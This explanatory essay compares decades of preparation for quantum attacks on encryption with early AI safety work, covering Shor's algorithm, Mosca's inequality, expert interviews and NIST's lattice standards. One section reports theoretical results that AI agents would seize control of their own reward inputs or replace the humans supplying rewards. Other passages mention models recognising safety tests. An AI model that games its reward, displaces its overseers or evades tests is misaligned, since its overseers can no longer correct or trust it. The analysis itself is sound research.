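# Post-quantum cryptography as a precedent for preparing early for transformative AI

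## The quantum threat to encryption and the case for acting early, 1994–2015

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) is cryptography that runs on ordinary computers and that cryptographers believe a quantum computer could not break. Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of objects such as atoms or photons. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has yet built one that large, but cryptographers have spent three decades designing replacements for that encryption, and governments and companies are now installing them.

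Few fields other than post-quantum cryptography have worked so long on a technological danger before it arrived. In 2014, researchers concerned about transformative AI (AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did) began asking in interviews and essays whether this precedent supported starting their own work decades ahead. The answer depends a good deal on what cryptographers knew in 1994 and why they thought it would be a mistake to wait until a quantum computer was built.

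### Public-key cryptography and Shor's algorithm

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt a message, so two people must share the key before they can exchange encrypted messages. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement by giving each person two keys, one published and one kept secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. The holder can also use the secret key to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the published key.

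Public-key methods are slow, so a web browser uses them only at the start of a connection, to check the site's identity and agree on a fresh symmetric key. A fast symmetric cipher then encrypts the data. An attacker who breaks the opening step gets the symmetric key without having to attack the cipher, as Educated Guesswork's *Securing Cryptographic Protocols Against Quantum Computers* explains.

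RSA, the best-known public-key system, works because multiplying is easy and factoring is hard. The user picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product, n. Anyone can encrypt a message using n and a second public number, but decrypting it requires a number that is easy to compute from the two primes and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to compute without them. A typical n has about 617 decimal digits, and no known method for ordinary computers could factor it in any useful time. The other common systems, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on a related problem called the discrete logarithm. A known number is raised to a secret power in a kind of clock arithmetic, and an attacker who sees the result must find the power.

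Shor's algorithm solves both problems. It turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one starts with a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and divides successive powers of 7 by 15. The remainders 7, 4, 13, 1 repeat every four steps, so the period is 4, and 7⁴ − 1 must be a multiple of 15. 7⁴ − 1 also equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. The factors of 15 are the largest number that divides both 48 and 15, which is 3, and the largest that divides both 50 and 15, which is 5.

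The trick fails if the period is odd or if the second bracket is a multiple of the number being factored. For a product of two different odd primes, a random starting number works at least half the time, and after a failure one picks another.

All of this was known before 1994, but the period for a 617-digit number is far too long to find by listing remainders. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gave a quantum method for finding it. The machine puts a vast range of exponents into superposition, a quantum state that combines many possibilities, and computes the remainders for all of them together. Measuring the result at that point would yield only one random remainder, so the machine first applies a Fourier transform, the standard tool for picking out frequencies. This makes the possibilities interfere like waves, so that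 those that fit the period reinforce one another and the rest mostly cancel. A measurement then gives a number from which an ordinary computer can usually work out the period, and a few repetitions make success almost certain.

Longer RSA keys would not keep a defender ahead of quantum attacks, because doubling a key's length makes the attack only about eight times as hard, according to Schneier (2018) in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*.

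Symmetric encryption is much less vulnerable to quantum attack, because a good cipher has no hidden period to find. The best general quantum attack is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds one item among N in roughly √N steps. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and Grover's method would cut the search to about 2⁶⁴ steps. A 256-bit key brings that back up to 2¹²⁸. Theorists have proved that no quantum algorithm can beat Grover's at blind search, so a much faster attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular cipher.

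### Whether anyone could build the machine

Shor found the discrete-logarithm method in April 1994 and the factoring method within days, as he recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022). The next month, the physicist Rolf Landauer raised the main objection, which was that quantum states are fragile. Without error correction, a computation of N steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in N. Factoring a number of cryptographic size takes about a billion steps, and experimental physicists considered an accuracy of one part in a billion impossible. In June, Unruh argued in *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* that contact with the surroundings limits how long any such calculation can run.

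Ordinary computers deal with errors by keeping copies and comparing them. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so for a while this method seemed unavailable to quantum computers. In 1995 Shor found a way around the problem. His code spreads the contents of one quantum bit, or qubit, over nine physical qubits so that the machine can check whether the nine are consistent without reading what they hold.

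In August 1996 two French experimentalists, Haroche and Raimond, were still doubtful. In *Quantum Computing*, they calculated that factoring even a four-bit number, "an absurdly modest application", would take about 20,000 operations on 20 qubits. For a 400-bit number, on the best hardware of the day, a qubit would have to keep its state undisturbed for about a year. They also argued that gates built on a large class of optical transitions could never perform more than roughly three million operations per disturbance, which would limit them to factoring four-bit numbers without error correction. They thought error correction would become exceedingly difficult beyond a few operations, because the correcting steps introduce their own errors.

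By the end of that year several groups had answered the last point in theory. They proved the threshold theorem, which says that if the error rate per operation is below a fixed level, error correction removes mistakes faster than it adds them, so a computation can run indefinitely with tolerable overhead. Preskill, in *Quantum Computing*, replied to Haroche at a conference in December 1996. He accepted that physics might impose a floor of around one error per million operations, but argued that hardware close to that floor could be good enough for large computations. The two sides roughly agreed on how good the hardware could get, but disagreed about what error correction could achieve with it.

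The theorem was only a partial answer. Preskill (2021) notes in *Quantum computing 40 years later* that it assumes errors are not too common or too strongly correlated. It does not explain how to build hardware that meets those conditions. The theorem removed the best reason for thinking that a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), one large and reliable enough to break public-key cryptography in real use, could never exist, but it did not indicate when one would.

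This gave defenders an unusual advantage. They had an exact account of the attack, including how the computation it requires grows with the size of the key, although nobody knew how to build a machine that could run it. They could tell which systems the attack would break and could check a proposed replacement against it with pencil and paper. People preparing for transformative AI have had nothing as definite to work from.

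### Why a future machine is a present problem

A quantum computer that has not been built yet can threaten messages sent today, because an eavesdropper can record them and decrypt them once the machine exists. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later". The worry is almost as old as Shor's algorithm. Preskill remarked in 1996 that a user might fear a message could be "stored and deciphered some time in the future".

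The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How fear of future quantum hacks could expose sensitive data now* acknowledges that no one knows how much encrypted traffic is being stored for quantum computers to decrypt later. Leaked rules of the US National Security Agency (NSA), quoted in CITP's *Is the NSA keeping your encrypted traffic forever?*, let it keep encrypted communications for as long as they are useful for codebreaking. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that the US intelligence act for 2015 allowed the agency to indefinitely keep encrypted messages it had collected incidentally. Neither document shows that anyone was storing traffic with a quantum computer in mind, but the NSA would not have needed new powers to do so.

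Signatures, unlike encryption, only have to be replaced before a quantum computer can forge them. A browser checks a website's signature when it connects, so an attacker who can forge that signature ten years later cannot go back and impersonate the site. Software updates are harder because people want a program's signature to stay valid for years, and a device whose update signatures can be forged cannot safely receive the fix either. Educated Guesswork therefore expected software signing to be among the first uses of post-quantum signatures.

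Some in the industry call the unknown date on which a CRQC arrives Y2Q, after the Y2K bug in software that stored years as two digits. In 2022 the Cloud Security Alliance (2022), an industry body, started a public countdown to 14 April 2030. The label conveys that a great many systems need repair before a deadline, but it misleads about the deadline itself. As Mabey (2022) points out in *How Y2Q and the Quantum Threat Differs from Y2K*, everybody knew the date of Y2K, and no forecasting method can give the exact date of a scientific breakthrough. A CRQC could also expose data recorded years earlier, which Y2K did not do. And everyone could see when the year 2000 had come, whereas a government with a working CRQC might well keep it secret.

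Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, found a way to reason about the problem without pretending to know the date. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems holding long-term secrets have to move well before the machine exists. His rule, now known as Mosca's inequality, uses three quantities. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take (finding and replacing the vulnerable cryptography in systems already in use), and z the number of years until a CRQC. There is trouble if

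x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years (x), needs 15 years to migrate to post-quantum encryption (y), and faces a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) in 20 years (z). An eavesdropper who stores a record sent today can read it from year 20, so it is exposed for the last 5 years of its required secrecy. A record sent in year 15, just before migration ends, must stay secret until year 40 and is exposed for 20 years, which is x + y − z. Every record sent before migration ends is exposed for some period, even though migration finishes five years before the CRQC arrives. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have had to begin migrating 20 years ago, 40 years before the CRQC's arrival.

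For most signatures x is close to zero, so the rule only requires finishing the migration in time. An organisation can also move its most sensitive systems first, which lowers y where x is highest. It is hard to estimate z, the time until a quantum computer can break the encryption. In 2015 Mosca put the chance that someone could break RSA with a 2,048-bit key at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. On those figures, anyone in 2015 whose x and y added up to more than 16 years faced at least an even chance of exposure, which was a reason for concern even if the machine was still years away.

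### The first defences

Two of the defences predate the quantum threat. In 1978 Robert McEliece proposed a public-key system built on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to repair garbled transmissions. The sender encodes a message with the published key and deliberately adds random errors. The receiver knows a hidden structure in the code that makes the errors easy to remove, but the code looks random to everyone else. But the key took up tens of kilobytes, hundreds of times the size of an RSA key, and for decades hardly anyone used the system.

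In 1979 Ralph Merkle described signatures that need only a hash function, a routine that scrambles data into a short fingerprint and is very hard to reverse. Each signature uses up a one-time key, and a tree of fingerprints ties thousands of these keys to a single short public key. Shor's algorithm does not help break either scheme. Neither man was preparing for quantum computers, so what later looked like foresight was partly luck.

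The third family, lattice-based cryptography, dates from 1996 and is now the basis of the main standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points. In hundreds of dimensions, it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given spot, or the shortest step between two grid points. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that random examples of one lattice problem are as hard as the worst cases of another. Cryptographers want this kind of assurance because they generate keys at random. The same year, Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman presented NTRU, a fast lattice-based encryption system. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many equations that are each slightly wrong, which proved a convenient base for encryption.

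A cryptosystem that resists Shor's algorithm may still be vulnerable to other quantum algorithms. Shor's own paper named finding a short vector in a lattice as a problem that a quantum computer might turn out to solve. Researchers held the first PQCrypto workshop in Leuven, Belgium, in 2006 and met regularly afterwards, but few of the people who designed quantum algorithms were trying to break the proposed systems. In the blog post *Post Quantum Cryptography* (2010), a quantum-computing researcher complained that the hours theorists had spent on quantum attacks against these systems came to "a very very small number", and warned of a "Shor, part II". Early work had produced candidates but not yet much reason to trust them, which takes years of failed attacks by capable people.

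Governments moved later. In August 2015 the NSA announced that it would change course. In the first wording, which ianG (2015) copied to a cryptography mailing list in *NSA has just recommended that Quantum is a threat*, the agency recognised only that "there will be a move" to quantum-resistant algorithms. Within days it published a revised version, *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, and committed to starting the transition itself "in the not too distant future". It told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves, which it had promoted for years, not to spend much on doing so now. It also told customers guarding secrets with a long intelligence life to add a layer of protection from large symmetric keys at once. This last instruction illustrates Mosca's x, since secrets that have to last longer require an earlier change.

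The announcement puzzled cryptographers, who had expected elliptic curves to last another decade or two. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) reviewed the rumours, including one that the NSA had secretly learned to break elliptic curves. They thought this unlikely, partly because nothing known from the documents Edward Snowden leaked suggested it, and partly because an agency would be foolish to promote a system whose weakness its adversaries might also find. Whatever the motive, they expected the statement to give post-quantum cryptography a tremendous boost.

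Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, guessed that a practical quantum computer was 30 to 40 years away, about twice as far off as the year by which Mosca gave even odds. He still thought it was time to start planning.

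## How AI safety researchers used the comparison, from 2014

Eighteen months before the NSA's announcement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had begun asking quantum-computing researchers how they worked on machines that did not yet exist. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was studying how to keep AI systems safe once they became more capable than people. Nobody knew how to build such a system in 2014, so MIRI was interested in other fields that had started work early. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, interviewed scientists from several of them.

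### The MIRI interviews

In February 2014 Muehlhauser interviewed Ronald de Wolf, a computer scientist at the Dutch research institute CWI, for MIRI's *Ronald de Wolf on Quantum Computing*. Muehlhauser suggested that quantum computing was "exploratory engineering", a term coined by Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, for studying what known physical laws allow before anyone can build it. De Wolf thought the label suited the effort to build a quantum computer, but he considered his own work on what such a computer could do closer to mathematics. He compared it to computer science in the 1930s, when Alan Turing proved that no computer could solve certain problems, before any large computer existed.

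Muehlhauser also asked whether people criticised the field as too speculative. De Wolf recalled physicists' doubts from the mid-1990s and said that error correction had only partly answered them, and that only a large working machine would settle the matter. He called the work speculative "but not unreasonably so", and added that some of it had already helped analyse ordinary computers. Muehlhauser said that MIRI's research was meant to be more speculative than quantum computing.

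He then asked for the probability of an uncontroversial 500-qubit quantum computer within 20 years. De Wolf put it above two-thirds, at a time when the best machines had a few qubits. Engineers reached 433 qubits in 2022 and passed 1,000 in 2023, about halfway through the 20 years. The forecast was right, but the number of qubits turned out to be a poor measure of the danger, because the machines of 2023 made far too many errors to run Shor's algorithm on a real key. A common estimate at the time was that breaking one 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and about eight hours, although researchers have since cut such figures sharply. De Wolf had seen the difficulty himself, and criticised the company D-Wave for building machines with many low-quality qubits.

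Muehlhauser ended by asking whether the world needed to abandon "Shor-breakable" cryptography within about 20 years. De Wolf said this would be wise, at least for sensitive data, and that it made sense to start immediately because security services were probably already storing encrypted messages.

Muehlhauser took this advice to Harry Buhrman, who had supervised de Wolf's doctorate. In MIRI's *Harry Buhrman on quantum algorithms and cryptography*, Buhrman agreed completely. He said people think they can wait to change their encryption because a quantum computer is 15 years away, if it ever comes, but this reasoning is incorrect because it ignores the messages that others have already collected. He advised users to ask how long a message has to stay secret, which is the x in Mosca's inequality. A credit card number may need only a year or two of protection, but anyone who needs secrecy well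 into the future should switch as soon as possible.

Buhrman admitted that nobody knew exactly which systems were quantum-proof. He therefore recommended encrypting twice, once with RSA and once with a new system, an approach engineers now call hybrid encryption. An attacker must break both, so if the new system proves weak, the user is no worse off than before, apart from the slower speed. People could therefore start using new systems before the research was finished.

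### A precedent that was mostly implied

Later that year, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) pointed out in *Exploratory Engineering in AI* that the main safety methods of the day, testing and formal proof, worked only on particular systems that already existed. They wanted to use the mathematical structure of broad classes of future AI agents to predict how those agents would behave. They cited as precedents the theory of spaceflight before Sputnik, Turing's work before the first computers, and the algorithms and error-correction techniques that researchers had devised for quantum computers. They did not mention post-quantum cryptography. They acknowledged that they were stretching Drexler's term "exploratory engineering" and that their theoretical models might never lead to useful designs.

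A slightly fuller statement came in March 2015 in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, a guest post for the Future of Life Institute. The byline names Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, but the introduction attributes the post to Muehlhauser. The post describes MIRI's exploratory work as "somewhat akin to quantum algorithms research" done long before any large quantum computer existed. The parallel is odd because the designers of quantum algorithms produced the attack on encryption, while MIRI was trying to produce a defence, as post-quantum cryptographers had done.

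For MIRI's *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* (2014), Muehlhauser asked Schell, a veteran of US military computer security, whether anyone had begun research on a security problem ten or twenty years ahead. Muehlhauser's example was Butler Lampson's 1973 work on the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Schell accepted the example and traced the effort back to US reports of 1970 and 1972. Neither man mentioned post-quantum cryptography, and Schell did not expect to find many more cases. He said that even the few he knew of were not notable for delivering results when the challenge arrived. He blamed business executives, whose rewards shrink the longer an investment takes to pay off, and a government that had lost its sense of urgency after the Cold War.

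The comparison did not come up in 2015 either. Muehlhauser had by then moved to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was asking computer scientists which security research for advanced AI might take decades. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) and *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015) cover insecure hardware, formal proof and AI-guided hacking. These texts mostly imply the precedent, through Muehlhauser's choice of interviewees and questions. None of them argues that post-quantum cryptography succeeded and that early work on AI safety could therefore succeed too.

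### Berger's criteria and the AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of AI, made a more systematic attempt to learn from history. It credits the criteria it used to Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who proposed them in 2015. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* defines six:

- Early action: people start work fifteen years or more before they expect the event.
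- Novelty: the event is unlike earlier problems.
- Low scientific concern: highly credentialed scientists are not very worried.
- Complex prediction: the forecast is more complicated than, for example, the basic physics of climate change.
- Specific solution: the response would be of little use if the danger never came.
- Little feedback: people get one attempt and cannot improve by trial and error.

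An effort that meets all six is in a difficult position. Some people had argued that AI safety work met them all and that very few successful efforts ever had. AI Impacts wanted to know whether such efforts had failed or people had rarely tried them, because only a record of failure would be a reason for pessimism.

Its best example was Leó Szilárd, the physicist who patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and later urged other physicists to keep their results from Germany. But even his success was doubtful, because the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, according to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises a study by Katja Grace. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project, though this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

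In April 2020 Rick Korzekwa looked for more cases as part of AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions*. He examined 20 leads for about 30 minutes each and rated them from 0 to 10 on Berger's criteria and on the severity of the threat. He then averaged the ratings, with weights of 20 for years in advance, 10 for lack of feedback, 5 for complexity of prediction, 3 for novelty, and 2 for each of the other three. Years in advance and lack of feedback therefore made up 30 of the total weight of 44.

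Szilárd, whom Korzekwa included for comparison, scored 7.24, higher than any of the new cases. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance was next at 7.11, followed by Open Quantum Safe, an open-source project that develops quantum-resistant cryptography, at 6.80. Preparations for the Y2K bug scored 5.76. Korzekwa also spent 45 minutes on the first PQCrypto workshop, held in 2006, but could not find enough information to rate it. The workshop would have been a better test than Open Quantum Safe, because its organisers acted earlier and with much less official support.

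One person assigned all the scores, and he called them highly subjective. He also estimated the range in which he would expect each score to fall after several hours of study, and on average the top of the range was 80% higher than the bottom. More than half of the cases might have scored higher than Szilárd. Raising Open Quantum Safe's feedback rating by two points would have put it ahead of him. The survey supports little more than that work on the quantum threat deserved further study.

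### Post-quantum cryptography against the criteria

Post-quantum cryptography fits well on lead time. Mosca later estimated a 50% chance of a break by 2031, 25 years after the 2006 workshop, and the threat had still not arrived when Korzekwa wrote. The precedent also fits fairly well on novelty, since no earlier machine had threatened nearly all public-key cryptography at once. The remedy was more familiar, because cryptographers had replaced weak algorithms before, whereas people working on AI safety have no experience of controlling a system more capable than themselves.

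Scientific concern is a weak point in the comparison. Physicists disputed whether anyone could build a large quantum computer, but once Shor had published his algorithm, experts agreed that such a machine would break RSA. MIRI's concerns about AI did not have that kind of expert agreement in 2014. The two cases have since become more alike, and in 2023 many prominent AI researchers signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

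Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, argued in *Assessing the impact of quantum cryptanalysis* (2020) that wide agreement attracts money and staff, which lowers the value of adding more. Well-funded bodies such as the US standards agency NIST were already working on replacements, and several credible candidates existed. If all of them failed, he thought symmetric keys and a network of private certificates could probably do the same job, though less efficiently. As a last resort, people could exchange keys physically, which might be enough to keep online payments going. He therefore advised philanthropists and officials not to prioritise the problem beyond supporting these organisations and paying cryptanalysts to keep attacking the candidates.

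A commenter objected that Sevilla had left out messages that an adversary had already stored, which no later switch can protect. Sevilla accepted the point but kept his conclusion. The objection is stronger than he allowed, because all his fallbacks protect only future messages. He was right to make an exception for cryptanalysts, since outsiders later broke some of the leading candidates during the official review. His argument is also hard to apply to AI, because a bank can go back to exchanging keys by hand whatever anyone else does, but a company that declines to build a dangerous AI system is still exposed to the systems others build.

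Korzekwa listed complex forecasting as one way the problem resembles AI risk. It is hard to forecast when a quantum computer will be able to break current encryption, but defenders who knew Shor's algorithm could design a defence without knowing the date. AI safety researchers, however, have to guess how a future system will learn, what goals it will have and what it will be able to do, and a mistake about any of these can make a safeguard useless.

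It is less clear whether the solution was specific. *Quantum is unimportant to post-quantum* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that the new standards are safer and more flexible than the old ones even if nobody ever builds a quantum computer. Engineers who have to install them are less enthusiastic. Valsorda's *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026) calls for a rapid switch but complains that everything post-quantum is annoyingly large. Without the quantum threat, it is hard to see who would have paid to replace so much working cryptography. Some AI safety work is easier to justify on other grounds, because a company that trains its models to follow instructions reliably also gets a better product.

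The comparison is weakest on feedback. Anyone could attack a proposed cryptosystem as soon as its designers published it, and a successful attack showed that it had failed. AI can now add to this scrutiny. In July 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the view that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, because the world is still changing cryptosystems.

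Feedback about when the quantum computer will arrive is much worse. Valsorda cites the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson, who compares asking when a quantum computer will factor 35 with asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion. Once error correction works, large computations may follow soon after small ones, so there may be no series of modest successes as a warning.

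For AI, the position is almost reversed, because researchers can watch capabilities grow from one model to the next but have more trouble testing a defence. A safeguard that works on today's model may fail on a more capable one, particularly if that model can recognise the test. Korzekwa found some feedback even in cases where he had expected none. He drew no firm conclusion about whether people preparing for AI will also get more feedback than they expect or whether AI is an unusual case.

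### Predicting the finished machine

De Wolf told MIRI that it was easier to predict the power of quantum computers in the long term than in the short or medium term. Large quantum computers of different designs can simulate one another with moderate extra computation, so theorists can ignore whether the qubits are electrons, photons or atoms. On a machine with only a few dozen or a few hundred qubits, that extra computation may determine whether a calculation is possible. This explains much of the cryptographers' advantage, since the large machines they cared about were the ones they could analyse.

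In 2014, AIXI was the closest thing AI had to such a model. It is an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work and gives simpler possibilities more weight. It adjusts the weights as it makes observations, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The full version cannot be computed, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on finite variants.

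In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AI agent would take control of their own inputs to give themselves maximum reward, much as laboratory rats keep pressing a lever that stimulates their brains and stop eating. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Hibbard found that an agent could avoid taking control of its inputs if it knew something about its environment in advance and had, instead of a reward signal, goals defined in terms of its own model of the world.

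Like Shor's, these results describe what a machine would do before anyone can build it. A theorem about the standard model of quantum computing applies to any large quantum computer, whatever its parts. But nobody has proved a similar link between AIXI and the AI systems companies went on to build, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. Muehlhauser and Hibbard conceded that some experts saw AIXI as an unpromising route to human-level AI, but replied that it was the first model of general intelligence precise enough to support formal arguments. Such arguments can reveal a possible failure, but they cannot establish whether a safeguard would work in a real system.

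### Which preparations can wait

Two terms in Mosca's inequality also have counterparts in AI. The years until a CRQC, z, become the years until transformative AI, which are just as uncertain. The migration time, y, becomes the time needed to develop safeguards and bring them into use, which could be long. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that people might have to study a complex AI system for years before they could trust it in hostile conditions, or only for months if the work on one system carried over to the next. For AI, y also includes research that nobody knows how to complete, whereas cryptographers could begin their migration with a list of candidate algorithms.

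The years that data must stay secret, x, have no good counterpart in AI. A quantum computer built in 2040 can expose what people wrote in 2030, but an AI system built in 2040 cannot harm people in 2030. Without x, the rule reduces to a warning of trouble if y is greater than z, as it does for most digital signatures. Buhrman's rebuttal of waiting therefore loses its main support when applied to AI. Someone who wants to wait need only show that y is short or will become short soon enough.

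AI itself might shorten the time needed to prepare by doing the research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered this possibility in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and accepted that some work can wait. Searching for drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster, and dangers from nanotechnology will probably come late enough for AI to help with them. But some challenges will arrive before AI can help, such as an attempt by a small group to seize power with AI of intermediate ability. Some preparations also take years, such as negotiating treaties and training officials.

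Other opportunities will disappear. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons and outer space that could last for decades, and the last major space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Setting these rules is the closest AI equivalent to copying encrypted messages now to decrypt them later, although governments can amend a treaty but can't take back a copied message. Rivals can also strike bargains today that a winner would later refuse. Two countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, but only while neither knows who will win.

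A later Forethought essay, *Which questions can't we punt?*, argues for deferring more. It advises AI strategy researchers to assume that most questions about the late stages of AI, including how to align superintelligent systems, should wait unless there is a particular reason to tackle them now. The essay says the limiting case of very advanced AI is sometimes easier to think about than the next few years, which is close to de Wolf's remark about quantum computers. But it concludes that people should work on the nearer period, because they have to make decisions there before much better help arrives. Its rough guess is that research capacity will be a hundred times greater in about five years.

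A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* replied that the prospect of AI doing the work later is a reason to discount early work, not to rule it out. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a question, work done now keeps about half its value, and at 90% it keeps about a tenth. Since some questions matter many times more than others, an important late-stage problem could still deserve attention today. The commenter doubted that the chance could often exceed 90%, because AI might become good at engineering well before it became good at philosophy, or the answer might be needed sooner than expected. One of the essay's authors thought higher confidence was often reasonable. Another commenter warned that it is risky to put off work with long lead times, such as building defences against biological threats, however good later advice may be.

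Post-quantum cryptographers never faced this argument in the same form, because nobody expected quantum computers to design defences against themselves. MIRI had already answered it for AI in 2015, in an agenda posted by Soares that gave priority to problems people could not delegate to future AI. MIRI reasoned that a system as capable as a human would have reason to improve its own eyesight, but if its makers had given it the wrong goals, it might have no reason to correct those goals.

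## How the replacement algorithms were chosen, 2016–2024

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit replacements for the public-key systems that Shor's algorithm would break. It published the submissions and asked everyone, including rival teams, to attack them. Reviewers had to judge defences against quantum computers more powerful than any that existed, and the first standards took nearly eight years to produce. In the last year of the main contest, researchers broke two prominent candidates using ordinary computers.

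### The rules and the rounds

NIST first had to define "secure". It defined secure encryption through a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and must work out which it is. The attacker may ask for the decryption of any encrypted message except the one received. A system fails if any feasible attack does noticeably better than guessing. For signatures, the attacker can collect genuine signatures on any messages and wins by forging one on a new message.

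NIST also set five security levels. At the lowest, breaking the system must take more computing resources than trying every key of AES-128, a standard symmetric cipher with a 128-bit key. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) admitted that this left room for dispute, because experts disagreed about how to weigh memory and quantum operations, and some estimates of the resources needed for lattice attacks relied on simulations and conjectures.

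Teams submitted 82 candidates by the deadline in November 2017, and NIST accepted 69 of them into the first round. It kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Seven of the 15 were finalists, and the other eight were alternates that needed more study or suited fewer uses. On 5 July 2022 NIST chose four algorithms to standardise and kept four others for a further round.

Many of the rejected algorithms were still unbroken. NIST was confident in the security of three finalists for encryption, Kyber, NTRU and Saber, but wanted only one because all three relied on similar lattices. It chose Kyber, partly for its speed and partly because it found the assumption behind Kyber's security slightly more convincing. NIST also negotiated with several patent holders and said it might switch to NTRU if they had not signed agreements by the end of 2022. It held back Classic McEliece, a descendant of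 the 1978 code-based system, because it expected the very large public keys to deter most users.

### Learning with errors

Kyber became ML-KEM, the main standard for agreeing on a symmetric key. Its security depends on a version of learning with errors, the problem Regev introduced in 2005. A toy example with two secret numbers, x = 4 and y = 7, shows the idea. The arithmetic takes place on a clock with 17 hours, numbered 0 to 16, so 18 becomes 1. Suppose Alice publishes two exact equations:

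5x + 8y = 8

3x + 5y = 13

Anyone can recover the secret by elimination. Multiplying the first equation by 5 and the second by 8 gives 40y in both, and subtracting leaves x = 40 − 104 = −64, which is 4 on the clock. A similar step gives y = 7.

Now suppose Alice adds 1 to the first right-hand side and subtracts 1 from the second:

5x + 8y ≈ 9

3x + 5y ≈ 12

The same steps give x = 45 − 96 = −51, which is 0 on the clock, and y = 16. Both answers are wrong, because elimination multiplied the small errors along with everything else. The error in x has grown from 1 to 13 on a clock with only 17 hours.

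With a few more equations, an attacker could still solve this example by trying all 289 possible pairs and keeping the one that nearly fits. ML-KEM has 512, 768 or 1,024 unknowns and a clock with 3,329 hours, so there are far too many possibilities to try.

Alice can still read messages despite the errors. Suppose she also publishes x + y ≈ 12, where the exact answer is 11. Bob adds this to the first equation and gets 6x + 9y ≈ 21, which is 4 on the clock. To send a 0, he sends the equation as it is. To send a 1, he first adds 8, about half the clock, which changes the 4 to 12. Alice knows x and y, so she can calculate the exact answer, 2. If she receives 4, it is two hours off, so Bob sent a 0. If she receives 12, it is seven hours off by the shorter way round, so he sent a 1. An eavesdropper who does not know x and y cannot easily tell a small error from a large one.

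NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024) describes ML-KEM, which works on the same principle but uses polynomials in place of single numbers and sends 256 bits at once. It also adds protection against attackers who can get other messages decrypted, as NIST's security definition allows. The polynomials give the equations a regular structure, which keeps a public key and an encrypted message to about 2,000 bytes in total. FrodoKEM, a rival without that structure, needed about 20,000.

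Regev proved that anyone who could efficiently solve random cases of learning with errors could also, with a quantum computer, find fairly short vectors in any lattice, even the hardest. Later researchers proved a similar result for the structured version of the problem. These proofs show that random keys are not an easy special case, but they do not show that the lattice problems are hard.

Finding the shortest vector in a lattice is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. But ML-KEM relies on an easier, approximate version, which the NP-hardness results do not cover, and nobody has extended those results to structured lattices. The proofs also describe how difficulty grows with size and do not show whether a particular key is long enough. To judge that, cryptographers estimate how much computation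 the best known attacks would need. During the third round, improved attacks put all three versions of Kyber slightly below their security targets when the estimates ignored the added difficulty of using memory. NIST therefore says only that ML-KEM is "believed to be secure".

### Rainbow

Rainbow, a signature system from 2005, was one of three signature finalists. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, and a valid signature is a solution that matches the document. Such equations are normally very hard to solve, but the signer can solve them using a hidden pattern.

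The pattern comes from an older system called Oil and Vinegar. It divides the variables into two groups, "oil" and "vinegar," and no equation multiplies two oil variables together. The signer picks random values for the vinegar variables, which leaves only simple linear equations in the oil variables. A secret change of variables hides the two groups from everyone else. Rainbow stacked several layers of this design to make signatures shorter and faster to check, but the layers gave attackers more structure to exploit.

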